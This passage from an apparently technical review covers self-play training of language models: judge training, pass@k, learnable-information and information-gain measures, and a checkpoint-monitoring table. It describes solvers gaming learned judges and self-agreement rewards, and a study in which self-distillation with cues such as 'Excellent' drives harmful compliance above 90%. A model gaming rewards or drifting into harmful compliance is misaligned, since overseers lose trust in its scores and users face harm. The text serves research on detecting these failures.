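After ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, scores had risen on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which other language models graded.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
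|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came without training the judge. The version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full version continued to improve through the tenth. Training the judge added 4.4 points on open-ended tasks and 1.7 on checkable ones. Chu and colleagues selected checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as proposer and solver, the full method raised the combined average by only 1.1 points.

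In a separate test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This is evidence that the judge did not learn to favor long or polished answers, which was a risk because combined answers could easily look more thorough.

*VeriFine* (2026) also alternates between improving the judge and the solver, on reasoning about physical actions. Its developers refine the judge using mistakes that the improved solver has exposed in it. The solver's score rose from 67.3 in the first round to 71.6 in the third.

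Labels based on how an answer was produced are easy to get, but the training loop has no way to detect when they become unreliable. Chu's group used the outside model only to analyze the labels. A trainer could run the same check on a sample of pairs in every round and leave out any type whose labels are wrong more than half the time. In J-Zero, that would have excluded the combined answers for the first three rounds.

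## Telling real improvement from apparent improvement

Most of the numbers that a training loop logs by default can rise in a bad run as well as in a good one:

- The loop's own reward rises when the solver improves, but also when the solver learns to agree with itself on wrong answers.
- Wins over the previous version can continue forever in a game with cycles, so a high win rate doesn't rule out high exploitability.
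- The number of problems the solver can sometimes solve rises when the proposer finds a kind that is easy to mass-produce, whether or not it teaches anything.
- A learned judge's score rises when the solver finds the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

A reliable checker doesn't help if it only checks material the training loop generates, as Choi and colleagues found with self-generated bugs. In all these cases, training can change the test as well as the model.

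### Counting solved targets

A fixed set of target problems avoids this, because neither the proposer nor the solver can alter the problems or the checker. Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of their 3,323 theorems that the solver had proved at least once, and fitted it with the curve

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of outputs the model has generated so far, used as a proxy for compute, and $R$ is the share of targets solved by then. $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches as $C$ grows. The curve is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$ at $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises around that point.

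Suppose $R_0$ is 40%, $A$ is 67%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1 million and $B$ is 1. The curve reaches 53.5% after 1 million outputs, 61.6% after 4 million and 64% after 8 million. Reaching 65.5% would take another 9 million, and no finite number of outputs would bring the curve to its 67% ceiling.

Bailey and colleagues took $R_0$ from the first data point and fit the other three values by least squares. They left out everything before 100,000 outputs because the fast early gains distorted the fit. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. Across 100 fits to random halves of the data, the ceiling's standard deviation was 1.1%, so they treat ceilings that differ by less than 1.1% as indistinguishable.

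Somewhat larger gaps are weak evidence too. If two ceilings each have a standard deviation of 1.1 points and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.6 points, the same size as the gap between the full method and the version without a guide. All 100 fits also came from a single run, so their spread doesn't include variation between runs.

The share of targets ever solved can only go up. If a solver proves 100 new targets in a round but can no longer prove 150 old ones, the number ever solved still rises by 100. Detecting this forgetting requires a measure of what the solver can prove now, such as the share of targets it proves at least once in its latest eight attempts (pass@8). In Bailey's full run, pass@8 rose steadily, so the solver was not forgetting old theorems as fast as it learned new ones.

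The count also rises through luck. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 15% chance of proving it at least once in 1,600 attempts, even if it learns nothing.

### A 7B prover against a 671B one

After 6.3 million outputs, Bailey's 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly 100 times as large, did with four attempts at each. But the procedures were very different. The smaller model made eight attempts at each target in each of about 200 rounds, or about 1,600 attempts per target, and trained on its own verified proofs of those same targets as it went. The larger model made about 13,000 attempts in total, with no training between them.

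Differences in compute per attempt don't offset this. If compute per attempt grew in proportion to the number of parameters, four attempts by the larger model would use about as much compute as 380 by the smaller one, excluding training.

Bailey and colleagues reasonably call the larger model's score a yardstick. The result is useful to someone who wants proofs of these particular theorems, but finding out which model is the better prover would require giving both the same number of attempts at theorems that neither has trained on.

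### Control runs

A rise on the target problems still needs a comparison, because extra training or extra attempts might have produced it without self-play.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same compute on the targets alone | Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done as well |
| Sampling from the starting model without training it | More attempts would have been enough |
| A frozen proposer | Training the proposer adds nothing |
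| A score taken after any copying stage and before self-play | The copying produced the gain |
| Several random seeds | The gain is luck |
| Contamination checks | The model has seen the test problems before |

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Bailey and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of three training objectives, then trained self-play with the rate that suited the best baseline. Any advantage from tuning therefore went to the baseline.

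*GameSmith* (2026) shows why each training stage needs its own score. Its method first trains a model to copy a teacher's play in synthesized games, then trains it further through self-play. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over 13 benchmarks was 62.5 after copying and 64.9 after self-play, so self-play added 2.4 points. When self-play started from the same copy-trained model but used SPIRAL's way of computing advantages, the average reached only 62.7. With GLM-4-9B, self-play added just 0.3 points.

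Gaps of this size are hard to interpret without repeated runs, and many comparisons in this field use only one run per method. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 points across five training runs of each model, measured on the average of seven mathematics benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 0.4, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.8 points about one time in six.

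Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that rewards can improve because a model recalls pretraining material instead of reasoning. Self-play also adds a way for test problems to enter training, since the proposer may reproduce benchmark questions from memory and the solver then practices on them. A trainer can search the proposer's output for near copies of test problems and test on problems published after the model's pretraining data ends.

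### More reliable or more capable

Even a well-controlled gain can mean either that the model now solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more consistently solves problems it could already solve sometimes. *Pass@k* helps to distinguish the two. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves each of four problems half the time, each of another four 5% of the time, and the last two never. The table compares two ways training could change the model.

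| Model | First four problems | Next four | Last two | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| Narrowed | 95% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Broadened | 80% | 10% | 5% | 37% | 70% | 99% |

The narrowed model looks slightly better if you measure only pass@1, but it can no longer solve four of the problems. Further training could not reinforce correct solutions to those problems because the model no longer produces any.

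Drawing exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. The usual method draws a larger number $n$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ attempts includes a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 77%.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied this test to Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models on programming and competition mathematics. The self-play models did better than the original models at small $k$ but worse at large $k$. This suggests that self-play mainly made existing abilities more reliable. The loss at large $k$ was not statistically significant, though, and Chae and colleagues consider it milder than the loss from ordinary reinforcement learning.

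They also argue that self-play can never go beyond the original model, because training can't reinforce a solution to which the model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability. A solution with a chance of one in a billion is not ruled out, but it is too rare to turn up in practice. Self-play could make such a solution likely in stages, by first training on easier problems that share some of its steps.

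Bailey's experiment offers evidence that this happens. Sampling millions of outputs from the untrained solver effectively measures its pass@k, with $k$ in the thousands. Self-play still solved more targets than sampling at that scale, whereas pure sharpening should lose its advantage as $k$ grows. Unlike Absolute Zero, Bailey's loop had real targets and a guide, and it ran for much longer. Any of these differences could explain the different result.

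The variety of the practice problems also seems to matter. *Beyond Pass@1* has the model use its own correct solutions to write new versions of existing problems, keeping the original answers as the answer keys. On two sets of competition problems, pass@32 was 18.3 and 22.8 points higher than with standard reinforcement learning. Standard training tends to reduce the variety of a model's solutions, so part of this advantage may come from preserving more of what the original model could do.

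The two measures can fall together in a failing loop. Wang and colleagues ran a plain proposer–solver loop for 15 rounds and tested five checkpoints on the same 500 problems, with eight solutions per problem.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
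| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

The number of distinct solution paths started to drop a round before accuracy did. The first drop was too small to rely on, but the later ones were large. Counting distinct correct solutions per problem is therefore a useful addition to pass@k, particularly on easier problems where pass@8 is already near 100%.

Chae and colleagues found declining entropy in Absolute Zero too. Entropy fell more slowly when they froze the proposer, perhaps because the shared model then received updates for only one role. They also tried rewarding the proposer most for a 50% pass rate, as R-Zero does. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower, which suggests this reward is not the main source of R-Zero's gains.

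### How much a batch of data can still teach

A trainer who tracks accuracy can tell that a loop has stalled only after it happens. Liu and colleagues propose examining the loop's training data instead. They argue that loops stall when they produce more data without more *learnable information*, meaning structure that a learner of limited capacity can pick up and reuse.

To define it, let $X$ be the data and consider every model $P$ that fits within a fixed budget of parameters and computation. The best of these, $P^*$, minimizes

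$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. The learnable information, also called *epiplexity*, is $|P^*|$. The second term at $P^*$ is the amount of information that still looks random to a learner with this budget.

Suppose a learner can choose among three models.

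| Model | Bits to describe it | Bits of data left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 9,000 | 9,100 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Detailed | 6,000 | 3,500 | 9,500 |

The medium model has the lowest total, so the data contain 2,000 bits of learnable information for this learner. A smaller learner that can only use the simple model gets 100 bits from the same data. One sentence repeated a thousand times contains little learnable information for anyone, because a tiny model can predict it. Random digits also contain little, because no model can predict them.

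Describing a neural network in the fewest possible bits isn't practical, so Liu and colleagues estimate the first term from the training loss:

$$\sum_i \log_2\frac{P_M(z_i)}{P_i(z_i)}.$$

$P_i$ is the model just before it first trains on token $z_i$, and $P_M$ is the fully trained model, so each term is the reduction in bits needed to encode one token. If four tokens take 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits to encode just before the model first trains on them and 1 bit each after training, the estimate is 10 bits. The loss drops almost immediately on trivial data and should hardly drop at all on noise, so the sum is small in both cases.

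A network can also lower its loss by memorizing noise. To limit this, the researchers hold out a tenth of the data and train on the rest. After each pass through the training data, they compute the estimate and add it to the loss on the held-out data, both measured per token. They use the pass with the lowest sum.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Absolute Zero's method and measured the data from nine successive iterations.

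| Kind of problem | Solver's reward, first and ninth iteration | Learnable information in iterations 1 to 9, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30, −0.15 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.15, 0.94 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Deduction | −0.04, 0.32 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

The solver's reward rose for all three kinds of problem, while the learnable information fluctuated without steadily increasing. Liu and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from reward alone whether a loop is still learning.

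The size of the jumps may reflect the estimation method more than the data. For each kind of problem, the values cluster around two levels, with little in between. This would happen if the best stopping point kept switching between an earlier and a later pass, since the estimate grows with each pass. A tiny change in the held-out loss could then change the estimate several-fold.

The experiment also had no loop that kept improving, so it can't show that learnable information grows steadily in such a loop. It may not have to grow, since a constant supply of new material in each round might be enough.

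Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that data can contain plenty of structure that is useless for the task. They recommend using it alongside accuracy.

### Comparing each round with the last

Wang and colleagues use a cheaper measure under a similar name. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. They then score the next round's text with it. If $\bar\ell(\mathcal{D})$ is the small model's average loss per token on a set of texts, the *information gain* of round $t$ is

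$$G_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1}).$$

A value near zero means that the new round is as easy to predict as the old one. With a perfect fit, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy:

$$G_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a loop asks two types of question equally often and then shifts to 90% of one type. The divergence is 0.53 bits and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, so the gain is exactly zero. A shift from 90% back to an even split has a gain of 1.27 bits. The measure therefore responds to new kinds of material but not to the loss of old ones.

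Wang and colleagues stop a run when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They tracked six self-training methods for 15 rounds each. In all six, accuracy rose, levelled off and fell. The gain first dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, though the exact number of rounds is uncertain because scores near the peak are close together. Reward variance, the solver's entropy and two measures of how varied the wording was gave no clear warning in the plain loop.

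The table shows how accurate the six models were, on average, at the checkpoint that each stopping rule selected.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average round selected |
|---|---|---|
| Always run 15 rounds | 39.01 | 15 |
| Stop when information gain stays low | 46.32 | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out problems stops improving | 47.01 | 7.7 |
| Choose the best checkpoint using the test itself | 47.15 | 7.7 |

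Almost any reasonable stopping rule recovers most of the loss. Held-out accuracy did slightly better than information gain, so it is preferable when labelled problems are available. Information gain is more useful when there are no labels, and it adds only 2.2% to the computation of each round with an 8-billion-parameter solver.

The measure can fail more seriously than by stopping a loop one round too early. New text can be hard to predict whether it is useful or meaningless, so a loop that drifts into ambiguous questions or gibberish could keep a high gain while its solver gets worse. Liu's definition separates structure from noise, at least in principle, but this measure does not. A change of subject can also make the measure unreliable. When the researchers switched a loop from mathematics to programming but kept scoring with the small model fitted to mathematics, the alarm came two rounds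 after the peak instead of one round before it.

### Safety behavior that capability tests miss

A loop can also change behavior that its reward and its benchmarks never touch. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a striking example in *self-distillation*, which trains a model to respond without a hint as it would have responded with one. Their main experiment repeats three steps:

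1. The current model answers a request with a short cue added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".
2. The model trains to give the same answer without seeing the cue.
3. The updated model writes the next answer.

The training set consisted of 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The cues contain no instruction to comply, and adding them to a prompt doesn't make the original models more compliant. But after several passes through the 20 requests, the models complied with most of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test that shares no prompts with the training set.

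| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B complies | Phi-4 14B complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| On 20 harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| On selected harmless requests | 83% | 70% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the harmless requests by searching for those whose updates would push the model most strongly toward compliance. Randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect. In another version of the experiment, a simulated user praised the model's answers, including its refusals, and Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 55%. It reached 64% when the user instead stated a harmless preference about explanation style before each answer. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not raise compliance.

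Two controls suggest that the repetition caused the rise in compliance. Compliance did not rise when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the first round of safe answers, or when they kept the original model as a frozen teacher.

The researchers hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that this effect compounds over rounds. Suppose a compliant opening starts with a probability of 1%, and the cue multiplies its odds by 1.3. With a frozen teacher, the probability stays near 1.3% however long training lasts. If each updated model becomes the next teacher, it reaches 66% after 20 rounds. The measurements are consistent with this hypothesis, since the trained models differed from the originals mainly in their opening words.

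The headline figures are close to a worst case because the researchers chose the checkpoint from each run that scored highest for harmful compliance on a validation set, excluding checkpoints with more than 5% garbled answers. The main results are averages over three seeds, but they cover only two model families. In the Qwen3 family, harmful compliance increased more in larger models, with a rise of 64 points at 32 billion parameters. The researchers have not tested whether it also increases when self-distillation teaches a useful skill such as programming.

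Capability scores alone would not have revealed the change, because the models did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on a test of following instructions. Anyone who repeatedly trains a model on its own outputs should therefore run the same safety test on each saved checkpoint, even if the training data look harmless.

### What to monitor

The thresholds below are starting points that a trainer should adjust after measuring how much each number varies between repeated tests. For example, with 440 questions and a compliance rate of about 30%, the measured rates of two checkpoints that behave identically can easily differ by up to 6 percentage points. The last two rows apply only to game-playing programs and image generators.

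| What to measure | How often | Reading that should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 and pass@8 on held-out problems with known answers | Every round | Pass@1 stays clearly below its best for two rounds; return to the best checkpoint |
| Targets solved so far, next to an equal-compute run without self-made problems | Every round | The baseline catches up |
| Pass@64, compared with the starting model's | Every five to ten rounds | It falls clearly below the starting model's |
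| The gap between the loop's reward and true accuracy, on a labelled sample of its own problems | Every round | The gap widens two rounds in a row |
| The spread of pass rates across problems | Every round | Nearly all are 0 or 1 |
| Information gain, if no labelled problems exist | Every round | It stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds |
| Compliance with a fixed set of harmful requests | Every saved checkpoint | It rises by more than chance explains |
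| A newly trained adversary's win rate | At each major version | It is higher than for the previous version |
| FID and the mode count | Every few thousand steps | Either one gets worse at several checks in a row |
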